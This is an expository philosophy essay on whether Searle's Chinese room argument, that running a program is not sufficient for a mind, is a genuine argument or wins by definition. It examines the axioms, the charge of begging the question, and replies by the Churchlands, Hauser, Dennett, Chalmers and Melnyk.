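# Whether the claim that a mere program cannot be a mind is an argument or a definition

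## What Searle claims, and what it is to win by definition

In the Chinese room argument, the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a computer program is not by itself enough for having a mind. He reasoned that a program only rearranges symbols according to their shape, that a mind has thoughts with meaning, and that no amount of rearranging shapes produces meaning. Critics have disputed for more than four decades whether this shows anything about minds. Some hold that Searle has only said how he will use the words "syntax" and "semantics", and that his conclusion follows from that usage. Whether they are right depends on exactly what he claimed and on what it means to win an argument by definition, a phrase used loosely for several different faults.

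Searle set out the argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with comments from other researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts 27 comments, though Searle later said there were 26. In a 1984 book, he reduced the argument to a short list of premises. He presented it to general readers in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, published in *Scientific American* in January 1990. In the same issue, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland accused him of assuming what he had to prove. Searle was still restating the argument in 2010, and he died in September 2025.

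### The room and the axioms

The 1980 paper began with programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will answer no, although the story does not mention it, and Schank's programs could give answers of that sort too. Some people in the field held that the machine literally understood the story, and that the program explained how human beings understand stories. Searle named this view strong AI. More generally, strong AI is the thesis that running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is enough for having a mind, whatever the hardware. It is the boldest form of computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Searle called the use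 of computer models as tools for studying the mind weak AI, and he did not object to it, since meteorologists use models to study the weather in much the same way.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined carrying out such a program himself. He sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols, and he knows no Chinese. He has a rule book in English for matching symbols with other symbols, and the rules pick the symbols out entirely by shape: take a "squiggle-squiggle" from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" from another. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are answers, and the rule book is so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. In the 1980 telling he also answers questions in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good.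 From inside they differ completely, because he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. Yet he has everything that a computer has when it runs the program. So, Searle concludes, no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs the program. (The commonest reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands.)

Searle's 1990 article puts the moral of the story into premises, which he calls axioms, and a conclusion:

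- Axiom 1. A computer program is formal, which is to say syntactic.
- Axiom 2. The human mind has contents, which is to say semantics.
- Axiom 3. Syntax alone is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
- Conclusion 1. Programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

In Axiom 1, a program is a set of rules for changing symbols according to their form. Searle takes his example from Alan Turing's early theory of computing: print a 0 on the tape, move one square to the left, erase a 1. The instruction is the same whatever the 0 stands for, and it could be part of a payroll program or a chess program. The material of the machine doesn't matter either, and Searle thinks one could in principle make a computer out of old beer cans, wires and windmills. A program is an abstract object, like the method of long division. An implementation is a physical process whose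 causal steps match the steps of the program, so a child working with pencil and paper implements long division, and so does a pocket calculator.

Syntax is the form of symbols together with the rules for handling them by form alone. A person who does not know Finnish can copy a Finnish letter perfectly without understanding it, because copying involves only the letter's syntax. Semantics is what the symbols mean. Searle extends the word to the content of mental states, or what a thought is about. When he thinks about the last presidential election, certain words go through his head, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

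In Axiom 3, Searle denies that handling symbols by their form is sufficient for meaning or constitutive of it. One thing is sufficient for another if having it guarantees having the other, as being in Paris is sufficient for being in France. A constitutive claim is about what something consists in, as opposed to what causes or accompanies it. For example, lightning consists in an electrical discharge, while thunder only accompanies lightning.

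Suppose that running some program were enough for having a mind. A mind has contents (Axiom 2), so running the program would be enough for having contents. But a program is nothing but syntax (Axiom 1), so some syntax would be enough for semantics, which Axiom 3 rules out. This derivation needs two assumptions that the printed axioms don't state, though Searle plainly intends both. The first is that "formal" means "purely formal", as it does in the 1984 version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Otherwise the meaning might come from whatever else a program has. The second is that having contents is part of what it is to be a mind at all, since Axiom 2 mentions only human minds.

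The argument depends mostly on Axiom 3, which Searle supports in more than one way. He introduces it as the point that the Chinese room demonstrated, but directly afterwards he writes, "At one level this principle is true by definition." He adds that one might define the two terms differently, but formal elements, which have no meaning of their own, would still be distinct from phenomena that do. It is not obvious what the room was needed to demonstrate if a definition already guarantees the axiom, and the remark about definition looks like a needless concession if the room does demonstrate it. The passage is some of the best evidence Searle's critics have that he wins by his choice of words.

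### What Searle leaves open

Searle complained that people confused his question with easier ones, and he goes through them at the end of the 1980 paper. He accepts that a machine could think, because human beings are machines that think. He also accepts that a man-made machine could think if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours, and perhaps if it used a different chemistry. He treats whether a different chemistry would work as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He accepts that a digital computer could think, though he considers this trivial, because if a digital computer is anything that we can correctly describe as running a program, then a brain is one. He answers no only when the question is whether something could think solely by virtue of running the right program.

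The 1990 article keeps the same limits. Searle calls it "up for grabs" whether other materials, such as silicon chips or vacuum tubes, might support thought. He also insists that adherents of strong AI hold that a computer with the right program must have thoughts, not merely that it might, because there is nothing more to thinking than running such a program. He even allows that it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness the way his own computers give off heat and a humming noise. He considers this scientifically out of the question, but his argument does not exclude it, since such consciousness would come from the hardware and not from the program.

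Searle's positive view is that brains cause minds through their specific biology, and that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He lists the first claim as a fourth axiom and draws further conclusions from it. Conclusion 1 does not use this axiom, so a reader can reject his claims about biology and still accept his case against strong AI.

Such a narrow target invites suspicion, because a tightly worded thesis is easier to refute by wording alone. Searle remarks near the end of the 1980 paper that strong AI, by its own definition, is about programs, and that programs are not machines. A critic may take this as an admission that he won by definition. Searle would answer that his opponents chose the terms, since their slogan was that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. From the start, he also made the same complaint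 against opponents who loosened those terms. Some at Berkeley suggested that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind requires, and that these would count as artificial intelligence. Searle replied that this trivialised the project by redefining it as whatever artificially produces cognition.

### Stipulation, analytic truth, begging the question and equivocation

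A critic who accuses Searle of winning by definition may mean that Searle stipulates a meaning, relies on an analytic truth, begs the question, or equivocates. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and one can be true of an argument when the others are false.

To stipulate is to decide how to use a word, and that decision can be inconvenient but not false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain that raimexes are rational without examining one. Most stipulations are harmless. A railway that prints on its tickets that "child" means anyone under sixteen has made no mistake about childhood. The mistake is to apply the result to the ordinary word, for example by arguing from the ticket's definition that fifteen-year-olds are immature. One sign of this mistake is how someone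 responds to counterexamples. If a philosopher offers an account of what people already mean by "know" or "free", a mismatch with usage is an objection to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but it is no objection to a stipulation. Someone who dismisses every such mismatch, yet still draws conclusions about the thing everyone else was discussing, has won by stipulation. Another test is to replace the disputed word with an invented one and see whether the other side still objects to the conclusion.

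"Strong AI" is a stipulated name, which is harmless as long as somebody holds the thesis it names. Searle could point to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, who wrote that computers understand in exactly the sense that human beings do. "Understand" is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 1997 that Searle was merely exploring facts about an English word, which people hesitate to use outside certain stereotypical conditions. On that view the dispute is verbal, meaning that the parties disagree only because they use a word differently.

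Searle answered a similar complaint in 1980, when critics told him that whether someone understands something is often a matter for decision. He agreed that understanding has degrees and borderline cases, but said he needed only the clear cases. He understands English, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, while his car and his adding machine understand nothing. This seems a fair answer to Newell and Simon, who had accepted the ordinary sense of "understand". It is weaker against Schank, who explained in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that by "understand" he meant that his program could build a linked causal chain of concepts representing what happened in a story. If that was all Schank meant, he and Searle could agree about everything the program does and still disagree about whether to call it understanding.

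An analytic truth is a statement that is true because of what its words already mean, so unlike a stipulation, it has to fit existing usage. An argument can rely on one without being flawed. Suppose a man claims an inheritance as the blood nephew of a woman named Anna, but the parish register shows that Anna was an only child. A blood nephew is the son of a brother or sister, and an only child has neither, so he is not her nephew. Most of the premises here are true because of what words mean, and only one is a fact from the register, but the argument may decide whether he inherits. It is a mistake to present an analytic truth as a discovery, or to try to settle a question of fact from analytic premises alone.

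One can test whether a premise is analytic by asking whether a person who denies it has misunderstood the language or got the facts wrong. A premise may have no possible counterexample and still not be analytic. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, water could not have been anything other than H2O, yet "water" and "H2O" differ in sense, and no one could have learned the chemistry by reflecting on the word. Axiom 3 might likewise be a necessary truth that nobody can learn just from the meanings of "syntax" and "semantics".

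An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings has used the word "murdering" to assume an answer to the disputed question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that question-begging arguments are valid and that their flaw is epistemic. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* quotes the philosopher David Sanford, who says that if the main purpose of an argument is to raise one's reasonable confidence in the conclusion, a question-begging argument never achieves it.

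To show that Searle wins by definition, a critic has to show that someone who believes strong AI would have no reason to grant Axiom 3 without first giving up strong AI. It is not enough to point out that his axioms rule out strong AI, because the premises of every valid argument entail its conclusion. Suppose a traveller reads that every train from platform 4 stops at Leeds, sees that her train leaves from platform 4, and concludes that it will stop at Leeds. Her premises entail that conclusion, but she has still learned something, because her reasons for believing them did not depend on it. Whether an argument wins by definition can therefore depend on the audience and on the reasons the arguer offers. Searle brings the same charge against the systems reply, whose defenders, in his view, insist without argument that the system must understand Chinese.

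Equivocation is a flaw in the reasoning itself, in which a word has one meaning at one step of an argument and another meaning at the next. In the textbook example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that the end of life is death and that the end of life is happiness, and the conclusion is that death and happiness are the same thing. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second. According to the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro, such an argument fails because no single meaning of the word both makes the premises true and makes the conclusion follow.

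In Searle's argument, the word to test this way is "program". A program is a set of rules, and in that sense Axiom 1 is hard to deny. But strong AI is a thesis about running a program, which is a physical process with causes and effects. The derivation of Conclusion 1 began with running a program and then relied on a premise about the program itself. If "program" means the rules throughout, Axiom 1 is true, but the conclusion may not contradict strong AI. If it means the running machine, the conclusion does contradict strong AI, but Axiom 1 needs a defence beyond the definition of a program. Searle considers this gap harmless because, he says, strong AI's own defenders hold that only the program matters, not the machine's physical features.

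## The charge that the premises assume the conclusion

Critics who accuse Searle of begging the question mostly object to Axiom 3, his premise that syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. Someone who believes strong AI and agrees that a program is nothing but syntax must think that some syntax is sufficient for meaning. Axiom 3 contradicts this, so she will want a reason to accept it. Searle sometimes said his thought experiment had shown the axiom to be true, and at other times called it a truth of logic or definition. These would be very different reasons to accept it.

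### Searle's descriptions of Axiom 3

In his 1980 paper, Searle argued directly from the Chinese room, without axioms. He added the axioms in later presentations, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Replying to his commentators in 1980, he wrote that running a program could not be constitutive of intentionality (a mental state's being about something), because an agent could run the program, as he does in the room, and still lack the right kind of intentionality.

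By 1984 Searle had given the premise a different status. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of the book he published that year, he writes that his argument rests on "a very simple logical truth", that syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics. In the numbered list of premises at the end of the chapter, he calls this a conceptual truth, which just spells out our distinction between what is purely formal and what has content. He now uses the room only to illustrate the point and remind us of something we knew all along. The philosopher Larry Hauser, in *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), quotes a similar passage from 1988, in which Searle adds that he is not relying on an intuition that he fails to understand Chinese. In 1989 Searle wrote that formal symbols "by definition" have no meaning except what someone outside the system gives them, in a sentence reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia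 of Philosophy.

Searle uses all of these descriptions in the 1990 article. He says that the room demonstrates Axiom 3 and that the axiom is true by definition at one level, and he tells the Churchlands that he didn't spend much time arguing for it because he takes it as a logical truth. He kept combining the descriptions in later work. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), Michael Shaffer quotes two remarks from a single page of Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In one, Searle says he "showed" a decade earlier that a program's syntax does not guarantee mental contents, and in the other he says that the argument rests on the simple logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Robert Damper reports in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* that Searle wrote in 2002 that the argument rests on two "absolutely fundamental logical truths",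 that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication.

These descriptions are more consistent than they look. Being a boy's uncle does not guarantee being older than him. That follows from what "uncle" means, but one can still demonstrate it to a doubter by describing a woman who gives birth to a son after her eldest daughter has had one. The description also reminds the doubter of something he already knew. An imagined case can therefore demonstrate a conceptual truth, and Searle could say that the room does this for Axiom 3.

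But nobody disputes that the youngest son in this family is an uncle, or that he is younger than his nephew. Defenders of the systems reply do dispute Searle's description of the room, because they think that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers them in the 1984 chapter by saying that the system has no way to get from the syntax to the semantics. He is then using the axiom to defend his verdict on the room, so he cannot also use that verdict to establish the axiom. (Hauser likewise complains that the room and the axiom take turns supporting each other.)

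Searle's remarks about logic and definition also tend to support a weaker claim than Axiom 3. He says that syntax is not semantics, that formal elements are distinct from phenomena with content, and that uninterpreted symbols are not identical to mental contents. All this could be true even if syntax were sufficient for semantics. Being scarlet is not the same as being red, for example, but whatever is scarlet is red. It may well be true by definition that form and content differ, but that does not establish the further claim Searle needs, which is that having the right form never guarantees having content.

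Searle also applies the phrase "by definition" to other premises in the 1984 chapter. He writes that our mental states have contents by definition, which concerns Axiom 2, though in the numbered list he calls the same claim an obvious fact about how our minds work. He also says that programs are purely formal by definition, which is Axiom 1. If all three axioms were true by definition, strong AI would be a contradiction in terms. That would be surprising, because the chapter begins with AI researchers, including Newell and Simon, who meant the thesis literally. They may have been wrong, but it is hard to believe that they had merely misunderstood the words "program" and "mind".

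### The Churchlands and the luminous room

The best-known version of the charge comes from Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, their companion piece to Searle's 1990 article. They begin with the reasons people had for believing in what they call classical AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by programming machines to manipulate symbols according to rules. According to Church's thesis, a finite set of operations, applied repeatedly, can compute any function that a person could compute by rote. Alan Turing showed that a very simple symbol-manipulating machine can compute all such functions. So if one of these functions describes how an intelligent person responds to the world, a computer with enough memory and time can compute it. The remaining task is to find the function and write the program.

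Neither Church's thesis nor Turing's result implies that a machine computing this function would actually think. Researchers in classical AI assumed that it would. They were betting that the right "internal dance of syntactic elements", suitably connected to inputs and outputs, can produce the same cognitive states that humans have. Axiom 3 is the claim that this bet must fail, so the Churchlands conclude that assuming it amounts to begging the question against the whole research programme. They say Axiom 3 is already carrying "90 percent of the weight" of Conclusion 1, that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. Replacing "syntax" with "programs" and "semantics" with "minds" turns the axiom into the conclusion.

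An argument can depend mostly on one premise without being faulty. In the case of the disputed inheritance, the conclusion depended almost entirely on the entry in the parish register, and nobody could reasonably object, because one can read the register without having decided who inherits. The more serious part of the complaint is that people who work in classical AI have no comparable way to check Axiom 3. The Churchlands say that the axiom may be true, but that Searle is not entitled to claim to know it. They accept that he offers the room in support of the axiom, but deny that the room is enough.

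They also have no stake in defending strong AI. They agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they think classical AI has poor prospects, because it fails at tasks that brains perform quickly and because neuroscientists have learned that the brain processes signals along millions of pathways at once. So they think Searle is probably right about the programs of his day, but their reasons do not depend on Axiom 3.

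To show how little the room establishes, they recall what earlier thinkers could not imagine. George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in air could constitute sound. William Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could constitute light, and some people in the twentieth century could not imagine that inanimate matter might constitute life. The Churchlands then construct an argument with the same form as Searle's:

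- Axiom 1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
- Axiom 2. Light is essentially luminous.
- Axiom 3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
- Conclusion 1. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

An imagined critic raises this argument soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. The critic supports his third axiom with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should fill with light. But it stays dark, and the critic concludes that nobody can make light just by moving forces around.

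Maxwell could answer that the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15. Pumping it once a second produces waves some 300,000 kilometres long, while waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The critic will reply that frequency is irrelevant, because on Maxwell's own theory a room with a bobbing magnet already contains everything essential to light. Searle says much the same about the Chinese room when people object that a man with a rule book would work absurdly slowly. Maxwell could also insist that the room is full of light, though of a kind too feeble for human eyes. The Churchlands think he would be right, but that people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. Someone who insists that the Chinese room understands Chinese, despite its slowness, is in a similar position.

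The Churchlands think Maxwell can make only three points in reply: the critic's third axiom is false and begs the question, however plausible it sounds; the experiment with the magnet shows nothing about the nature of light; and only further research can settle whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. They recommend that defenders of classical AI answer Searle in the same way, except that they leave open whether his axiom is false.

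According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker later drew a stronger conclusion. He thought Searle had slowed the computations down until we no longer call them understanding, just as the man with the magnet slows the waves down until we no longer see them as light. The Churchlands' criticism doesn't depend on this. Even if speed is irrelevant to understanding, it could still be a mistake to infer that a system lacks something because it seems to lack it.

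### Searle's dilemma

Searle replied in the same issue that the two cases are not analogous. The account of light, he says, is causal throughout. Physicists could investigate what electromagnetic radiation does, but 0s and 1s have, as symbols, no physical powers to investigate. If the Churchlands mean syntax in the formal sense, he argues, it has only abstract mathematical properties and no causal powers, so it is nothing like a magnet. If they mean the physical states of a machine running the program, there is an analogy with magnets, but it does not help strong AI, whose defenders say that the machine's physical features are irrelevant.

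This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that meaning will turn out to come from the hardware. Suppose engineers discovered that silicon computers understand Chinese and beer-can computers do not, although both run the same program. That would be a discovery about silicon, and strong AI would be false.

The dilemma is less convincing against a defender of strong AI who says that meaning is produced by the way the machine's causes are organised. Two computers made of different materials can run the same program because the same pattern of causes and effects occurs in both, with states of one kind regularly bringing about states of another. Causes can therefore matter even if the material doesn't. A steel lever and an oak lever of the same proportions both cause the same multiplication of force, provided that neither bends. Searle comes close to admitting this when he writes that the only power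 symbols have is to cause the next step in the program when the machine is running. The philosopher John Haugeland went further, in a reply that Damper summarises. He said that no serious researcher believes syntax alone is enough, because nothing counts as a program unless a machine could run it, and AI is itself a proposal about which kind of causal powers a mind requires. Whether "program" may cover this much depends on how one defines it, but neither side of Searle's dilemma applies to a defender of strong AI who uses the word this way.

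Searle could fairly ask why a pattern of causes should produce meaning any more than a pattern of symbols does, and the Churchlands do not claim to have an answer. But asking this does not show that the pattern could not produce meaning, which Searle needs to show to support Axiom 3.

He also complains that the Churchlands treat strong AI as the claim that computers might turn out to think, not that they must. Calling for more research can still make sense if the claim is the stronger one, because one can propose a claim about what something consists in as a hypothesis and then look for evidence. Maxwell's hypothesis was a claim of this kind. If light is nothing more than electromagnetic radiation, then anything that gives off the right kind of radiation must give off light, yet people still had to find out that this is what light is.

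The comparison with light has a more serious weakness. Physicists could measure how light behaves, calculate how electromagnetic waves should behave, and see whether the two agreed. It is much less clear what anyone would compare for meaning. The Churchlands say that people have only an "uninformed commonsense understanding" of the semantic phenomena that science would have to explain. So they don't give, or claim to give, any reason to expect that meaning will turn out to be computation, as light turned out to be electromagnetic waves.

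Much of their criticism survives, though. Berkeley and Goethe found true things inconceivable, so a defender of strong AI can reasonably ask for more than the intuition that shuffling symbols could not conceivably amount to understanding. Searle would say that Axiom 3, unlike the critic's axiom about forces, is a logical truth. If it is, the comparison fails. But he has to show this to people who doubt it, and so far he has only asserted it.

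### Hauser's reconstruction

Hauser instead asks whether Conclusion 1 follows from the axioms. He translates them into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". P means "is a Program", capitalized to refer only to those programs that strong AI holds to be enough for a mind. F means "is formal", S means "has semantics", and M means "is a mind". The symbol ∀x means "for everything", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "it is not the case that".

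- Axiom 1. ∀x (Px → Fx): every Program is formal.
- Axiom 2. ∀x (Mx → Sx): every mind has semantics.
- Axiom 3. ¬∀x (Fx → Sx): not everything formal has semantics.
- Conclusion 1. ¬∀x (Px → Mx): not every Program is a mind.

In this form, Axiom 3 means only that at least one formal thing lacks semantics. Hauser thinks this is surely true, and his example is the uninterpreted calculi from logic classes. Such a calculus is a set of symbols, not yet given any meaning, with rules for combining them. But it need not be one of the Programs.

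Suppose the world contained only two formal things. One is an uninterpreted calculus, which has no semantics and is neither a Program nor a mind. The other is a Program that has semantics and is a mind. Axiom 1 is true in this world because its only Program is formal. Axiom 2 is true because its only mind has semantics. Axiom 3 is true because the calculus is formal but has no semantics. But Conclusion 1 is false, because the only Program is a mind. The argument is therefore invalid, since its premises can all be true when its conclusion is false.

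It would follow that no Program is a mind if Axiom 3 were strengthened to "nothing formal has semantics". But Hauser points out that this stronger axiom is false, because the sentences on a printed page have both syntax and semantics. It also goes beyond Searle's claim, which is only that syntax doesn't guarantee semantics.

Hauser's better repair uses modal logic, the logic of what is possible and what is necessary. He has some warrant for this in Searle's own writing, because in 1989 Searle explained Conclusion 1 as the claim that it is possible to have the program without the mind. In the repaired version □ means "necessarily", and X stands for any property at all:

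- Axiom 1. F(P): being a Program is a formal property.
- Axiom 2. □∀x (Mx → Sx): necessarily, every mind has semantics.
- Axiom 3. ∀X (F(X) → ¬□∀x (Xx → Sx)): no formal property necessarily brings semantics with it.
- Conclusion 1. ¬□∀x (Px → Mx): being a Program does not necessarily bring a mind with it.

This version is valid. By Axiom 1, being a Program is a formal property, and Axiom 3 covers every formal property. So there is a possible situation in which something, call it *a*, is a Program and has no semantics. By Axiom 2, *a* is not a mind in that situation. So it is not necessarily true that every Program is a mind, which is Conclusion 1.

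Hauser accepts Axiom 3 and thinks the repair makes Axiom 1 harder to defend. Strong AI concerns running programs, and he argues that running is a physical process in time, so being a running program is not a purely formal property.

Hauser's two versions also make the charge of begging the question more precise, although he does not press the point himself. A defender of strong AI can accept that some formal things lack semantics. Logicians' practice is good evidence for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a logician first lays down the symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and has to supply any interpretation separately. It may even be true by definition that symbols without an interpretation have no meaning. But nothing follows from this about the Programs. To get a valid argument, Searle needs the claim that no formal property guarantees semantics, including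 the property of being a Program. A defender of strong AI who accepts Axiom 1 denies the claim for exactly that property.

Axiom 3 can therefore look more secure than it is. A reader who thinks of a page of logical symbols may find it obvious that syntax is not enough for semantics, and may not notice that the argument needs this to be true of every possible program. Searle's remark that the principle is true by definition "at one level" is easy to accept about the page of symbols, but he needs a further reason to extend it to the programs in dispute.

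A general premise does not beg the question merely because an opponent claims to have found an exception. If an inventor says he has built a perpetual motion machine, a physicist can reject the claim by citing the conservation of energy. The inventor may protest that the law assumes his machine does not work, but physicists had excellent evidence for the law before he built anything. Searle would be in the physicist's position if he had evidence for Axiom 3 that did not come from a prior rejection of strong AI.

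Shaffer argues that Searle does not, and that asserting Axiom 3 as a logical truth just asserts the conclusion. He makes the same objection to the usual systems replies. They say that the room understands Chinese because its operations have the same structure as a Chinese speaker's, which assumes that structure is enough for understanding. Searle has no more reason to grant that assumption than his critics have to grant Axiom 3.

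Shaffer's own objection is that Searle cannot infer the general claim about syntax from the man's failure to understand Chinese. He describes a possible world much like ours, except that a law of nature makes semantic properties emerge from sufficiently rich systems of syntax. In that world, the man in the room might understand nothing, even though richer syntax would produce meaning. Shaffer thinks nothing in Searle's story rules out such a world. Donald Nute, in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids* (2011), answered that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, that is, how much is possible or necessary according to that premise.

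Hauser's formulas suggest a possible answer. In the modal version, Axiom 3 requires only that each formal property occur without semantics in some possible situation. A world where a special law of nature ensures that rich syntax always comes with meaning is not a counterexample, because the same syntax could occur without meaning in a world that lacks the law.

This defence limits what the argument shows, however, because Shaffer adds that his imagined world may be the actual one. If it is, computers running rich enough programs will understand what they say, and Conclusion 1 will still be true, since it requires only that such computers fail to understand in some possible world. Hauser makes a similar point with the example of beheading, which does not logically guarantee death but is sufficient for it in practice. Searle can accept all this, since he said from the start that he was attacking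 the claim that programs must produce minds. But the valid version of the argument does not settle whether any computer will ever understand Chinese.

### What reason a doubter could accept

Searle begs the question if a person who doubts his conclusion has no independent reason to accept Axiom 3, the premise about syntax and semantics. Some of the reasons he gives would not persuade her. In *Can Computers Think?* he says that all or nearly all of the disputants agree to his axioms. When he explains what they agree about, he mentions that brains cause minds and that programs are purely formal, but he does not mention Axiom 3, and refers only to "certain other things that we know". Calling the axiom a logical truth would not persuade her either, because she doubts that it is true at all.

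One of the two remaining candidates in what Searle wrote is the Chinese room itself. Someone undecided about strong AI can imagine following the rule book and ask whether anyone or anything in the room understands Chinese. Their answer counts as an independent reason only if it does not rest on a prior belief that syntax is never enough for semantics.

The other is an argument Searle gives in 1990 in answer to the charge of begging the question. He says one can recognise a logical truth by the inconsistencies that arise when one tries to imagine it false. So he supposes that the symbols in the room do carry Chinese thoughts, then points out that the man could just as well take the same symbols to stand for chess moves.

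## The charge that the terms are defined so that strong AI must fail

Even if Searle has a good reason for Axiom 3, and syntax is never enough for semantics, some critics would say that he refutes strong AI only by his choice of words. Searle once wrote that since programs are "defined purely formally or syntactically" and minds have content, it "follows immediately" that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind. If he defines a program as something that nobody ever expected to think, believers in strong AI can accept his conclusion without changing their view.

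### The program on the shelf

In *Fast Thinking* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett examines the words "by itself" in Searle's conclusion that no program by itself is sufficient for having a mind. If they mean that the program is not running, the conclusion is obvious, because such a program is only a sequence of symbols and cannot cause anything. It cannot even add 2 and 2. AI researchers did not dispute this. They thought that a machine running the right program would have a mind, and Searle has to refute that claim. Dennett suspects that some people find Searle's conclusion obvious because they confuse a running program with one that is not running.

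He does not accuse Searle of the same confusion. He takes Searle to mean that if an object has no mind, nobody can give it one by programming it, that is, by changing which of its states lead to which others. This seems a fair reading, because the man in the Chinese room is running a program, not just storing one. Searle's premises are less clearly about running programs.

At the end of the chapter, Dennett rejects all three premises. He accepts Axiom 3 for programs that aren't running, but he holds that the right program, running on a fast enough machine, is sufficient for derived intentionality. Philosophers usually ascribe this kind of meaning to things like words and maps, which are about something because of how people use them, and contrast it with the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts. Dennett believes all intentionality is derived. For the same reason, he rejects Axiom 2, that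 minds have contents, as he thinks Searle means it. In his view, no mind has contents that are intrinsically about things and to which the thinker has privileged conscious access.

Dennett argues against Axiom 1 that people do not agree on whether a program is a purely formal object. At the time, courts were hearing cases about whether two programs that do the same things in the world but differ syntactically count as one program. If the specification of a program includes details of its embodiment, the program is not purely formal. If it includes no such details, Dennett says, the program is not even syntactic, just a pattern of marks "as inert as wallpaper". He seems to mean that marks count as instructions only in relation to some machine that responds to them in a regular way.

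Dennett's claims about Axioms 2 and 3 depend on his own theory of intentionality, which he defends elsewhere in the same book. Someone who thinks her thoughts are about things regardless of how anyone interprets them will not accept that theory. His doubts about Axiom 1 do not depend on it, and other critics have developed them further.

### Running a program

Hauser argues that Axiom 1 is false of running programs, which are the only candidates for thought, since nobody supposes that a copy of a program on a diskette thinks. He then argues that running is not a syntactic property. Two copies of the sentence "Ed ate" printed in different typefaces have different shapes but the same syntax, which is why they are copies of one sentence. Likewise, the instructions stored on a diskette and the operations a machine performs when it follows them are instances of one program, so they have the same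 syntax. But only the machine's operations are a running program, so the difference between running and not running can't be a difference in syntax.

Searle's obvious repair is to grant that running a program involves more than syntax, but say that it guarantees only that some physical process follows the formal rules. He would then have to revise Axiom 3 as well, and claim that no physical process, however complicated, could produce meaning just by following formal rules. That is much harder to present as true by definition than a claim about uninterpreted marks on paper.

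David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), makes the gap easy to see with a parody:

- Recipes are syntactic.
- Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
- Cakes are crumbly.
- So implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

All three premises are true. A recipe is a piece of text, having a certain syntax does not make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly. Yet the conclusion is false, because a competent cook who follows a good recipe will get a cake. The mistake is to move from a premise about the text to a conclusion about following its instructions, since the result can have properties that the text lacks. Chalmers thinks Searle makes the same mistake when he moves from what programs lack to what their implementations must lack.

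The parody shows that the argument is invalid as it stands, but programs may still differ from recipes in a way that helps Searle. A cake is crumbly because of flour, eggs and heat, which the recipe specifies. A program does not specify the physical materials that run it. If a recipe's only instructions were to mix the first thing with the second and then apply the third, someone could follow it perfectly with sand, gravel and water and not get a cake. To answer Searle fully, a critic would have to show that minds do not depend on ingredients in the way cakes do.

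### Two accounts of what a program is

The philosopher Andrew Melnyk, in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI* (1996), offers Searle a way to close the gap between programs and their implementations, and then argues that Searle is not entitled to it. Melnyk thinks Searle assumes that a program is a set of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it must move to state S2 and produce output O1." These states are abstract, because very different machines can run the same program. On this account, to run the program a machine needs only a physical state for each abstract state, such that it moves between the physical states exactly as the rules require and would also have done so if it had received other inputs.

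On this account, Axiom 1 is true even of running programs. The rules of syntax specify how symbols may relate to one another, and if we treat the machine's states as symbols, programming it consists entirely in relating those symbols to one another.

Melnyk also finds support for Axiom 3 that Searle did not give. A student could learn every rule for combining Russian words into sentences without knowing what any of the words meant. She would have only her teacher's word that she had learned a language and not a meaningless system the teacher had made up. A logician can likewise reinterpret the letters in a formula without changing the rules for using them. Melnyk therefore concludes that if the account of programs is right, Searle's argument is probably sound.

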